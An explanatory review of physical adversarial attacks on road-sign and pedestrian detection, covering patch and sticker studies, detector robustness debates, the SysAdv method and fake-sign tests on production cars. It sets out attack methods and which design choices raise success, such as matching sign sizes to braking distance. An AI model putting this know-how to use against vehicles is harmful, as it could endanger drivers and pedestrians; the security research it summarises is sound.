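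More recent measurements suggest that fooling a classifier from many distances and angles mainly requires a larger pattern. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) studied adversarial patches that by default covered 20% of the target object. Larger patches generally succeeded more often, although every size failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Penalising strong colour changes had little effect on where the patches worked. An attacker may therefore be able to tone down a patch's colours without making it much less effective, but shrinking the patch would generally make it fail more often.

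How much a pattern's visibility matters depends on who sees it. Stickers on a stop sign only have to stay up until a car arrives, and graffiti is often left in place for a long time. Visibility is a bigger problem for someone trying to walk past a guard, who may notice the pattern.

### How well current patterns survive

Yuan and Zhang also measured the success of printed patches in the physical world. They attached patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 300 positions. Every patch aimed to produce one particular wrong label from an image classifier whose internals the researchers had. Overall, 45.26% of the photographs fooled it, but the rate depended heavily on the view:

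| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 m to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | No result given |

The patches worked best from nearby and roughly in front. The high figure for steep angles at middle distance is an exception, perhaps because different objects dominate different cells. Beyond 3 m the patches failed at least three times out of four, and a car has to recognise a sign from much farther away than that.

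To find out which design choices matter, Yuan and Zhang reconstructed 59 real scenes in software from photographs, inserted the patches and rendered them from new positions. Without EOT, a patch had almost no success away from the view it was calculated for. Mild random transformations helped slightly and strong ones helped a great deal, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective. Patches trained only against blur, noise and compression failed from most positions.

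Their tests also cast doubt on the common practice of evaluating a patch by warping a flat image of it and pasting it into a photograph. For views from under 1 m at more than 45°, this method predicted a success rate of 59.85%, while the printed patches achieved 0.19%. High success rates from pasted patches are therefore poor evidence that a printed patch will work from the side.

Blur is a separate problem from viewing angle. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of fine detail at a distance by building patches out of small areas of uniform colour. The optimiser adjusts both the colours and the boundaries between the areas. The patches were designed to stop YOLOv2, a detector, from finding people. On digital images, an older patch reduced the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection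 quality, from 100 to about 25, and the best of the new patches reduced it to about 16. Merging the colours after the optimisation had finished brought no benefit, so the coarse structure has to be part of the search from the start.

Bagley and colleagues tested the patches physically by displaying them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filming them from 2 m to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45° to either side. The new patches generally did better than the older one. All of them tended to weaken with distance, but with large jumps that the researchers could not fully explain. When real people carried the patches, the attack usually failed if they moved or turned the patch.

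Adversarial patches seem able to work despite motion blur. In tests reported in *ARMOR* (2026), researchers put patches on three palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors and filmed them at speed. An undefended detector's confidence that it was looking at a car was only 0.11, compared with 0.59 for a detector trained to resist such patches.

Printing restricts the attacker's palette, but this too matters less than the range of views. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs seen from the air. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the reproduced colours were on average about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then compared decals limited to the measured colours with decals using an idealised palette. The limit made the attack stronger against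 some models and weaker against others.

Requiring one decal to work on many vehicles and from many positions reduced success much more clearly. On 24 simulated views, a printable decal calculated separately for each view succeeded every time. A single printable decal for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same views, and one with unrestricted colours on 58%. In simulations against the same model, the printable decal also became much less effective with height. Seen from almost directly above, it worked in 69% of cases at 19 m to 30 m but in only 4% at 50 m to 63 m.

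Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, applied it to two model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down distances. The attack never succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the simulated range of heights, but the sample was too small to tell whether printing had ruined the attack or the attack had been weak from the start. With no successes in 21 trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% simulated rate that the researchers used for comparison.

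The strongest recent results come from attacks that simulate the setting in much more detail. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 70 real driving scenes, adds animated pedestrians who walk, run and pass behind obstacles, and optimises a clothing pattern across the scenes, movements and lighting. Averaging over frames can hide a few in which the detector recovers, so the method also penalises differences between neighbouring frames. This penalty directly addresses the Illinois group's voting argument, because a vote or a tracker depends on such recoveries.

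On scenes not used for training, the pattern hid pedestrians from three detectors in 72.88% of cases on average, compared with 43.64% for the best earlier method. Including movement in the optimisation helped most. On one detector and one set of scenes, success fell from 84.95% to 59.83% when the researchers optimised the pattern on people in a fixed pose. In films of a real pedestrian wearing the pattern, the detector found the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. With the best competing pattern, it found the person in 55.7% of frames at night.

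These rates are far better for the attacker than Yuan and Zhang's, but the tasks differ. Clothing can cover the torso, arms and legs, while Yuan and Zhang's patches covered a fifth of the object. To hide a person, the attacker also just needs the detector to miss them, whereas Yuan and Zhang counted an attack as successful only if the classifier output one chosen label.

In both studies, the headline results also depend on access to the target model. In simulated tests, Wang and colleagues tried a pattern made for one detector on 15 others. Its success rate ranged from about 19% to 82%, and averaged 29.2% on the four that find objects from a text description. Bagley and colleagues physically tested their patches on models they had not designed them for, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". An attacker who does not know which model a camera system uses therefore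 cannot count on the success rates that researchers achieve when they have access to the model.

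## Does fooling a classifier also fool a detector that must find the object first?

Stickers on a stop sign made classifiers label it as a speed limit sign, but the researchers had first cropped the sign out of each video frame by hand. A car's software needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. In October 2017, the Illinois group argued that because of this difference, the danger from such stickers was unproven.

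### How a detector finds a sign

The dispute mostly concerned two detectors. One of them, Faster R-CNN, works in two stages. First, a network proposes boxes that may contain an object. Then a classifier labels each box as a type of object or as "background", while another part of the network corrects the box's coordinates.

YOLO does all this in a single pass over its grid. Version 2 has 19 by 19 cells, with five boxes for each cell and 80 possible labels. The program multiplies its confidence that a box contains an object by the box's highest label probability, and discards the box if the result is low. Where several remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the best one.

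An attacker has to change only one label to fool a classifier, but to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, the attacker has to keep the stop-sign score below the threshold in all 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 boxes, because the detector reports the sign if even one box reaches the threshold. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) describes a widespread belief that these many candidate boxes work like an ensemble and make detectors naturally robust.

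The boxes are also imprecise. Researchers usually score a box by intersection over union, the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover, and often accept 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of the sign's width scores 0.5, because the two boxes share 2/3 of the sign's area and cover 4/3 of it in total. The adversarial pattern may therefore be off centre or partly cut off when the detector labels the box, in addition to every change that the camera's movement causes. YOLO also uses pixels from outside a box to label it, and the attacker doesn't control the sign's surroundings.

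None of this had protected detectors from digital attacks. In March 2017, Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, cut the mean average precision of a Faster R-CNN model from 72.07 to 3.36 with changes too small to see. The same changes in shuffled order left it at 71.97. The boxes did make the attack harder, because altering a picture makes the detector propose new ones, which it may label correctly. Xie and colleagues solved this by attacking about 3,000 boxes per picture instead of about 300, so that most new boxes would be within a few pixels of one already attacked. It remained unclear whether a printed object could also fool a detector.

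### The October rejoinder

Lu and colleagues ran off-the-shelf versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and drive-by videos from the sticker experiments. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they detected the posters and stickered signs about as well as clean stop signs. YOLO began to miss signs at a larger apparent size than Faster R-CNN did, but this happened with clean signs too. Lu and colleagues give no detection rates because they thought the effects so strong that there was "no point in significance testing".

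Lu and colleagues attributed the earlier success to the cropping. The classifiers took 32-by-32-pixel images, so signs 200 and 50 pixels wide both ended up about 32 pixels wide. Apart from some lost detail, the classifier received much the same image from near and far. Cropping can also remove most of the slant. A flat sign photographed from 60° to one side looks half as wide as it is tall, and stretching the crop into a square restores its proportions. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the stickers withstand changes in distance and angle. They also suspected that small crops make the attack easier, since each contains 1,024 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on at least 4,096.

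The criticism of the cropping is largely sound, although the sticker paper had not described its crops in detail, so Lu and colleagues had to infer how tight they were. Eykholt and colleagues varied the crop at random while calculating the stickers, which may have helped the pattern tolerate a misplaced box. However, they did not test this on a detector and called attacks on detectors outside their paper's scope.

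The detector test is weaker evidence. The attackers had calculated their stickers for small road-sign classifiers, so running YOLO on the videos only tested whether the attack transferred. It showed that those stickers would not hide a sign from YOLO, but not whether stickers calculated for YOLO would. Lu and colleagues wrote that there was not yet evidence of a physical object that could fool a detector, and that finding such a pattern or disproving its existence was an important challenge.

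### Why would errors line up across viewpoints?

The October paper also raised a theoretical puzzle. A network that does well on test pictures can't be wrong about many of the pictures it is likely to receive, so adversarial examples must fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. Yet attackers can find one close to almost any picture, which means the errors must run through the space in something like thin tubes.

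If one altered sign fools the network from every distance and angle, the network must get a whole three-dimensional set of pictures wrong, one for each combination of distance and two viewing angles, even though nobody trained it to make errors in this pattern.

Lu and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that networks learn from pictures of objects seen from many sides, so their errors might have a similar structure. They thought this needed compelling evidence, because it would mean that a network generalises better across viewpoints than across labels. They preferred the simpler explanation that close cropping had removed most of the variation in viewpoint. This is plausible for a flat sign, but it can't explain why a classifier labelled a printed turtle a rifle from many angles. Turning a solid object brings new parts of its surface into view, which cropping can't undo.

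In December, three of the same authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), proposed something closer to the first explanation in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They suggested that tiny perturbations work by accumulating small numerical effects, which are easily disturbed, while obvious patterns work through the network's ability to recognise patterns, which copes better with change. They tested this by halving the resolution of attacked pictures and enlarging them again. With small perturbations made for single pictures, the number of signs that Faster R-CNN detected rose from 0 to 10 out of 10. With a large pattern made for many views, it rose only from 1 to 8 out of 110. The result fits their hypothesis, but the large pattern was also much stronger, which might be enough to explain the difference.

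### The sceptics fool a detector

In the December paper, the researchers mainly set out to build the kind of object they had doubted. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each and marked the sign's eight corners by hand, so that software could paint the same pattern onto the sign in every frame. For each frame, they found the highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave any box. They then adjusted the pattern in very small steps to lower the average of these scores.

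They printed three patterns, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed them while driving past. The two milder patterns had little effect. Faster R-CNN detected one of them in 65% of frames and a clean sign nearby in 58%. The third pattern was much more extreme, and its success depended on the background. These detection rates combine the published counts for a bright and a dark print at all distances:

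| Background | Clean sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 92% | 17% | 27% |
| Sky | 63% | 49% | 64% |

The altered sign was 30 inches wide and the clean one only 20, which should have made the altered sign easier to detect. The pattern therefore clearly had an effect when the signs were seen against trees. Against the sky, the detector often missed the distant clean sign too, so that comparison is less informative.

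The attack worked best from far away. In distant frames, Faster R-CNN found the altered sign 16% of the time and the clean sign 56% of the time. In near frames, the figures were 81% and 91%. The July argument for voting over frames was based on the opposite assumption.

Lu and colleagues still considered the box prediction "a form of natural defense", because every pattern that worked across views needed large changes to the sign. When they limited the changes to a small area, the attack worked only occasionally, and only on distant signs.

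Another group fooled a detector with stickers in the same month. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes attaching two coloured rectangles to a real stop sign and running YOLO v2 on video of it. *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the detector missed the sign in almost all frames and found it only from about a metre away. The group had not yet published success rates or a full method.

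### Posters and stickers in 2018

The method followed in Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their first patterns had failed whenever the sign moved from its original place in the picture, much as the Illinois group's argument about shifting boxes would predict. The remedy was to move and rotate the sign at random during optimisation, which adds position to the conditions that the attack averages over. The attack lowers

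J = max P(s, b), taken over all grid cells s and boxes b,

where P(s, b) is the probability that YOLO assigns to a stop sign in box b of cell s. Once the largest of these values is below the detection threshold, all the others are too. The researchers also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because their early patterns were blocky and lost their effect with distance.

They filmed each sign starting 9 m away and continuing until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They computed the attack for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN columns show how well it transfers to another detector.

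| Pattern | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

A majority vote over all the outdoor frames would have defeated the attack on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLO. The attack may transfer less well than the table suggests, because this version of Faster R-CNN reported only objects it was at least 80% confident about, which makes a miss more likely. The researchers also gave no matching figures for a clean sign.

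The same paper also reports an appearing attack, in which YOLO v2 detected stop signs that were not there. With several copies of a sticker on a cupboard or an office wall, this happened in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The camera stayed within about 3 m.

### ShapeShifter on the road

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, ran a test much closer to the one the Illinois group had attempted. They used EOT against Faster R-CNN and averaged the attack over all of its proposed boxes as well as over simulated views. Because the step that prunes overlapping boxes has no usable gradient, they ran the first stage normally in each round, treated the surviving boxes as fixed, and calculated the gradient only through the second stage. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the word "STOP" white so people could still read it.

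Indoors, they photographed the signs from 15 positions between 1.5 m and 12 m away. A pattern designed to make the detector output "person" succeeded in 87% of the photographs, and in 93% the detector's top answer was not "stop sign". A subtler version of the pattern achieved only 13% on both measures. Like the December patterns, these attacks needed a conspicuous change.

For the road test, they put an altered sign beside a real one in a parking lot and drove towards them from about 60 m at 8 to 24 km/h, filming 24 frames a second. They tested three patterns this way, for a total of 1,217 frames. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame but the altered signs in only one, which is too few for a vote across frames or a tracker to recover the sign. In most of the remaining frames it found nothing where the altered sign stood, and in the others it usually reported a person or a sports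 ball.

This showed, contrary to the sceptics, that one printed pattern could defeat a standard detector throughout an approach, with the whole scene in view. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) then extended the range and angles. They disrupted the detector's internal features as well as its output, and used backgrounds where stop signs normally appear. Their stickers covered 20% to 25% of the sign. Between 5 m and 25 m away, the stickers hid the sign from YOLO v3 in an average of 60% of frames from straight ahead and 83% from an angle of 60°.

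### Does the tested detector match the one in use?

The Illinois group also argued that an attack on one component is weak evidence about a system that uses a different one. ShapeShifter's transfer test supports this. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of the sign that was designed without a particular wrong label as its target. Six detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" pattern transferred better, hiding the sign from three of the seven detectors in most photographs.

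Later measurements suggest that transfer depends heavily on the models involved. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that a patch built on YOLO v5 to hide pedestrians succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLO v2, while patches built on YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Some attacks transfer between designs much more easily. Patterns that Zhao and colleagues built on Faster R-CNN worked on four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average success rate of 95% for fake stop signs on two-stage detectors, though making a detector report a sign is a different task from hiding one.

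The distinction between classifiers and detectors may matter less here than the network's backbone, the part that turns pixels into features. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) digitally attacked a Faster R-CNN. Because a model that outlines objects shared its backbone, the attack also cut that model's mean average precision from 19.8 to 1.5. The precision of another Faster R-CNN, which had a different backbone, fell only from 31.8 to 17.0. They also printed a ShapeShifter sign and drove a test vehicle towards it. The sign fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m, but the outlining model still found it at both distances.

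Training also affects how well these attacks work. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), the early attacks targeted the stop-sign label of general-purpose detectors, which recognise no other road sign. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) tested three detectors trained specifically on road signs. It digitally added patches to photographs of 14,651 real signs, matching each sign's angle and lighting and using one patch design per sign type. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches, close to the size of the 2018 stickers, raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate from 4.3% to 50.0%. A single patch 10 inches square raised it only to 15.4%. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on adversarial examples missed 13.9% of signs with the two large patches.

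Those attackers had full access to the detectors, so an outsider would probably do worse. However, a patch made for one sign can do better than a single design used on thousands of signs. Chen and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in 2018, when they wrote that most real systems probably do not use an off-the-shelf detector and would have little reason to detect sports balls.

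## Does hiding a road sign from the detector make a commercial car miss it?

Hiding a road sign from the detector usually doesn't make a car miss it, according to two studies by a group at the University of California, Irvine. ShapeShifter's printed sign had fooled a standard detector for almost all of a car's approach, but the detector is only the first stage of a driving system, and later stages can keep track of a sign after the detector loses it. The group tested published stop-sign attacks on a complete driving program in a simulator in 2023, and published attacks on production cars in 2025. Most failed in both settings, but the reasons they failed are less reassuring than the number of failures.

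### Earlier attacks in a complete driving program

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested three attacks printed on full-size stop signs: Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 attack on YOLO v2, Zhao and colleagues' pattern, and a newer attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers stood each sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone from the driving lane, from 45 m down to 4 m, whereas earlier researchers had mostly moved the camera straight towards the sign. They then measured how often four detectors found the sign in each 5 m stretch.

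The simulator used these measurements to remove detections at random, so if an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames over some stretch, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there. The rest of the system was a tracker, a route planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from openpilot, a driver-assistance program. The car made ten runs for each combination at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and none of the original attacks made it cross the stop line.

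The tracker explains this result. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 20 m and 15 m from the sign, YOLO v3 detected Zhao and colleagues' sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was still following it when the car had to brake.

The group contrasts the absence of violations with an attack success rate of more than 70% on one detector, YOLO v2. That figure flatters the attack, as the detection rates for the clean sign show:

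| Distance from sign | Clean sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m to 5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5 m to 10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 m to 15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15 m to 20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20 m to 25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25 m to 45 m | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over all nine stretches. It is 71.2% for the altered sign, but a clean sign would have a rate of about 66%, because YOLO v2 never detected it from beyond 20 m. Between 10 m and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. In this case, the attack added very few misses for the rest of the driving program to correct.

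The finding of zero violations also depended on the settings. In a further test, the group tried the attack by Jia and colleagues at 35 mph with different tracker and braking settings. The attack still caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it caused them in up to half the runs. The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/2a, or about 20 m for the harder braking and 36 m for the gentler. A car that brakes gently therefore has to detect the sign from farther away, when it is smaller in the image and easier to hide. But the group gave no matching figures for a clean sign, which YOLO v5 detected in only about a quarter of frames between 35 m and 40 m.

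Another simulation, in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), gave a different result. A car in the CARLA driving simulator stopped correctly for a clean sign, but braked late and passed the sign when it carried older patterns by Chen, Eykholt, Lu or Yang. Both results can be right, because the same delay can be harmless or dangerous depending on how much spare braking distance the designers left.

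### What SysAdv changed

After this failure, the Irvine group designed SysAdv with the whole car in mind. It consists of two changes that an attacker can add to an existing attack. Both concern the range of sign sizes used in EOT, the method that averages an attack over simulated views.

One change makes the sizes match a real approach. A camera forms an image of width s = L·f/D, where L is the sign's real width, f is the focal length and D is the distance. Suppose the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v, with a camera that takes η frames a second. By the time the sign has grown to width s, the camera has taken

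F(s) = (D₀ − L·f/s) · η/v

frames. The derivative, F′(s) = η·L·f/(v·s²), gives the number of frames at each size. It falls with the square of s, so a car sees a small sign in far more frames than a large one.

Earlier attacks had usually trained on sign sizes drawn evenly from a range. Suppose a sign is 10 pixels wide at 40 m, 20 pixels at 20 m and 80 pixels at 5 m. On a steady drive from 40 m to 5 m, the sign is less than 20 pixels wide for 20 of the 35 metres, or 57% of the frames. If an attacker draws sizes evenly between 10 and 80 pixels, only 14% of the training views are that small.

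The attack by Jia and colleagues favoured large signs in much the same way. In 80% of its training pictures, the sign took up between a tenth and half of the picture's width. In the other 20%, it took up between a hundredth and a tenth. By the inverse-square rule, if a car passed through the whole range, the sign would be in the smaller group of sizes in about 92% of frames. The researchers favoured large signs because the optimisation often failed to converge with small ones.

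SysAdv's other change is to hide the sign only at distances where detecting it could prevent a violation. Once the car is closer than its minimum braking distance, detecting the sign is too late to help. Beyond the detector's maximum range for a sign without the pattern, the sign would be missed anyway. The attacker converts these two distances into the sign's size in pixels and trains the pattern only for sizes between them.

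Training for a narrower range of sign sizes also makes the optimisation easier. In a simulated test on YOLO v2, a pattern trained for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign 68.3% of the time between 10 m and 15 m. A pattern trained for 30 to 416 pixels never hid it at that distance, although it did much better from under 5 m, where hiding the sign doesn't help the attacker.

The group printed new signs and repeated the procedure. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It leaves out combinations in which the car also failed to stop at unaltered signs.

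| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New sizes only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 2022 attack, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

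On average, the two changes together raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points. Speed made a large difference because a slower car can react later, when it is closer to the sign and the patterns work less well. The group reached even the 10% in the fourth row only after adding a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels.

These results undermine the sceptical view that the zeros show attacks have little practical impact. The same driving program that coped with every earlier attack failed against attackers who knew its braking distance, which is easy to estimate. But the attackers also had full access to the detectors, which an outsider would not have with a commercial car. The group named commercial systems such as Tesla's as the next to test.

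### Thirty combinations on four production cars

The 2025 study, presented at the NDSS security conference, tested published attacks on four production car models, using 30 combinations of an attack and a car's sign-reading function. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 failed, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

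The percentage from the original papers mostly reflects how many frames caused a known research detector to make a mistake, while the Irvine group's reflects how often an unknown commercial system ended up with the wrong sign. The drop therefore combines at least two effects: patterns made for one model often fail to transfer to another, and a car's software can correct some of the errors that do transfer.

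The 6.67% figure is an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker picks an attack and a car at random. Someone who can rent the target model can test several patterns beforehand and use only one that works. With either of the two successful combinations, that attacker could expect to succeed every time, but only against cars with that system. UC Irvine (2025) quotes the lead author, Ningfei Wang, as saying that making such stickers would take only a computer with a graphics card, a colour printer and free software.

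The result is strong evidence that an attack's success on research detectors doesn't reliably predict its success on commercial cars. It is weaker evidence that commercial cars are safe from an attacker who prepares for a particular model, because the study tested existing attacks rather than designing a new one for each car.

### How a car remembers a sign

The group found that many of the failures are likely due to a design it calls spatial memorisation, which is common in current commercial systems.

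1. The camera sees a sign, and the detector recognises it at some point during the approach.
2. The system stores the sign together with its position on the road.
3. If the detector then loses the sign, the system keeps the stored result.
4. The system drops the sign only after the car has passed its position.

Under the majority vote that the Illinois group proposed, many wrong frames would have outweighed a few correct ones. With spatial memorisation, a single correct recognition can be enough for the car to register the sign. The car also remembers the sign for longer than an ordinary tracker would, since a tracker deletes an object after a fixed number of missed frames.

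This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car looks for a sign ten times during an approach and the outcomes are independent. A hiding attack that works with probability p each time must work all ten times, which has probability p¹⁰. An appearing attack that works with probability q each time needs to work only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

| Success rate at each moment | Real sign hidden throughout | Fake sign seen at least once |
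|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 9.6% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90.4% | Almost 100% |

A hiding attack that fools the detector nine times out of ten therefore fails against the car about two times out of three. A fake sign that the detector ignores nine times out of ten still gets into the car's memory about two times out of three. To have an even chance of fooling the car, a hiding attack needs a 93.3% success rate at each moment, while a fake sign needs only 6.7%.

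A memory of this kind would also make SysAdv less effective. At 35 mph, a camera taking 20 frames a second captures about six frames per 5 m. The improved pattern for YOLO v5 hid the sign in 93.4% of frames from 20 to 25 m away, 99.7% from 25 to 30 m, and all frames from farther away. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden until the braking point in about 65% of approaches. The simulated car with an ordinary tracker ran the sign every time. At 25 mph the attack would almost never work, because the same pattern hid the sign in fewer than half the frames from 15 to 20 m.

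### Why real frames are not independent

Conditions such as light last for much of an approach, so a detector's mistakes tend to cluster, as they did in the tests of majority voting. This clustering helps a hiding attack. Suppose the attack works at every moment on half of all drives, perhaps because the light is favorable, and with probability 0.8 at each moment on the others. Its average success rate is still 0.9, but it now hides the sign throughout on (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 55%, of drives. In the extreme case, where the attack works for all of a drive or none of it, the figure is 90%.

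The same clustering makes a fake sign less likely to work. If the detector has no chance of accepting it on half of the drives and a 0.2 chance at each moment on the others, the average chance is still 0.1, but the fake gets through on only about 45% of drives. In the extreme case this falls to 10%. Because correlation between frames narrows the gap between the two attacks, the figures of 35% and 65% overstate how much the memory favours a fake sign.

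An attack's average success rate over all distances is a poor guide to whether it will fool a car that remembers signs it has detected. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work all the way to the braking point. If it always works at nine distances and never at a tenth, it averages 90% but never hides the sign throughout. A fake sign only has to be detected over one stretch before the braking point, so one that always works at a single distance out of ten averages 10% but gets through every time. Success can vary this much in practice. The SysAdv pattern for YOLO v5 hid the sign in 99.7% of frames between 25 m and 30 m but in only 4.3% between 10 m and 15 m.

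Clustering also casts doubt on part of the 2023 result, because the simulator dropped detections independently in each frame. One of the trackers in the group's later tests deletes an object only after 40 missed frames in a row. If each frame has a separate 60% chance of a miss, the chance that 40 given frames are all misses is about one in 750 million. On a real road, a shadow or an awkward angle could hide a sign for all 40 frames. The simulation probably made it too hard for the attacks to make the tracker delete the sign.

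How easily a system stores a sign matters as much as how long it keeps it. The trackers in the 2023 study began to follow an object only after three or four detections in a row. If a car had ten independent looks at a sign and required four consecutive detections to store it, a fake with a 10% chance of being detected at each look would be stored only about 0.06% of the time. Under the same rule, an attack that hid a real sign 90% of the time at each look would almost always work. A stricter rule for storing signs could thus give hiding attacks the advantage over fake signs. Researchers can't see the rules inside commercial cars, but their results with fake signs suggest that at least some systems store signs easily.

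### Fake signs on production cars

Wang told UC Irvine that spatial memorisation makes a sign harder to hide but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". A follow-up later in 2025, with two authors from the Irvine group, tested the idea on two production car brands.

The attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* uses a text-to-image model to design pictures that look like logos or street art. The method isolates the main object in each picture so that it doesn't optimise the background, and it discourages legible words such as "STOP". In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

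One of the cars could not read stop signs, so the researchers used a fake 5 km/h limit sign. On the other car, they also tried a fake "children crossing" sign. They printed the pictures as posters, placed them in front of the car or to one side, and drove past ten times for each arrangement. Between runs they moved the car away so that nothing stored from one run would affect the next. The fake sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of drives.

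This fits the memory model, though the attack was also strong in single frames. In separate daytime videos, a research detector accepted the fake speed limit in about 98% of frames. The fake stop sign better illustrates the effect of memory because the detector accepted it in only 47.8% of frames at night. The researchers argue that memory would raise this to 100% over a car's whole approach to the sign, but they didn't test the fake stop sign on a production car.

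A car that displays a false sign won't necessarily stop for it. In a simulated driving system, the new attack made the car stop in all ten runs, while older fake stop signs never did. The researchers attribute the difference to the distance at which the attacks work. One of the older patterns fooled the detector only once the car was about 15 m away, too late to affect its decision.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, found a similar need for persistence in the CARLA driving simulator. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia. The picture stopped the simulated car when it was on a signpost, but failed in all ten runs when it was printed on one pedestrian's T-shirt, because it was too small. They then split the picture between two pedestrians, positioned so that the halves lined up from the car's camera. The car didn't stop when the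 pedestrians stood still, but it stopped in up to 50% of runs when they walked alongside the slow-moving car and stayed in view.

These simulated cars needed to see a false sign for some time before they stopped. Production sign readers with a long memory may display a false sign after a shorter look, but whether a car would brake for it was not tested in the drives past the posters.

### Misread speed limits

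The earliest successful attacks on production cars changed the number the car read on a sign, rather than hiding or inventing a sign. This was partly because cars could make only limited use of signs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, chose speed limits because most commercial systems recognised nothing else. A year later McAfee, a security company, wrote that modern vehicles did not yet use stop signs to apply the brakes. Hiding a stop sign would therefore not have changed how those cars drove.

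Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, tested an unnamed production car without access to the inner workings of its sign reader. They trained their own classifiers on German speed signs and used EOT to design perturbations in shades of grey that resemble wear or sun damage. They expected fewer than 5% to transfer to the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so they first screened about 1,500 candidates on a television. They filmed the screen at various angles from up to 15 m away and ran the pictures through a different classifier. About 100 candidates fooled this classifier in more than 90% of usable views, and the researchers chose a small set of these to print.

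They placed the signs around a test track in the Negev desert, drove past at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs worked on almost every lap. They counted a sign as successful if the car read the intended false limit or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, as it sometimes did. They counted a sign as a failure if the car read the true limit or showed nothing.

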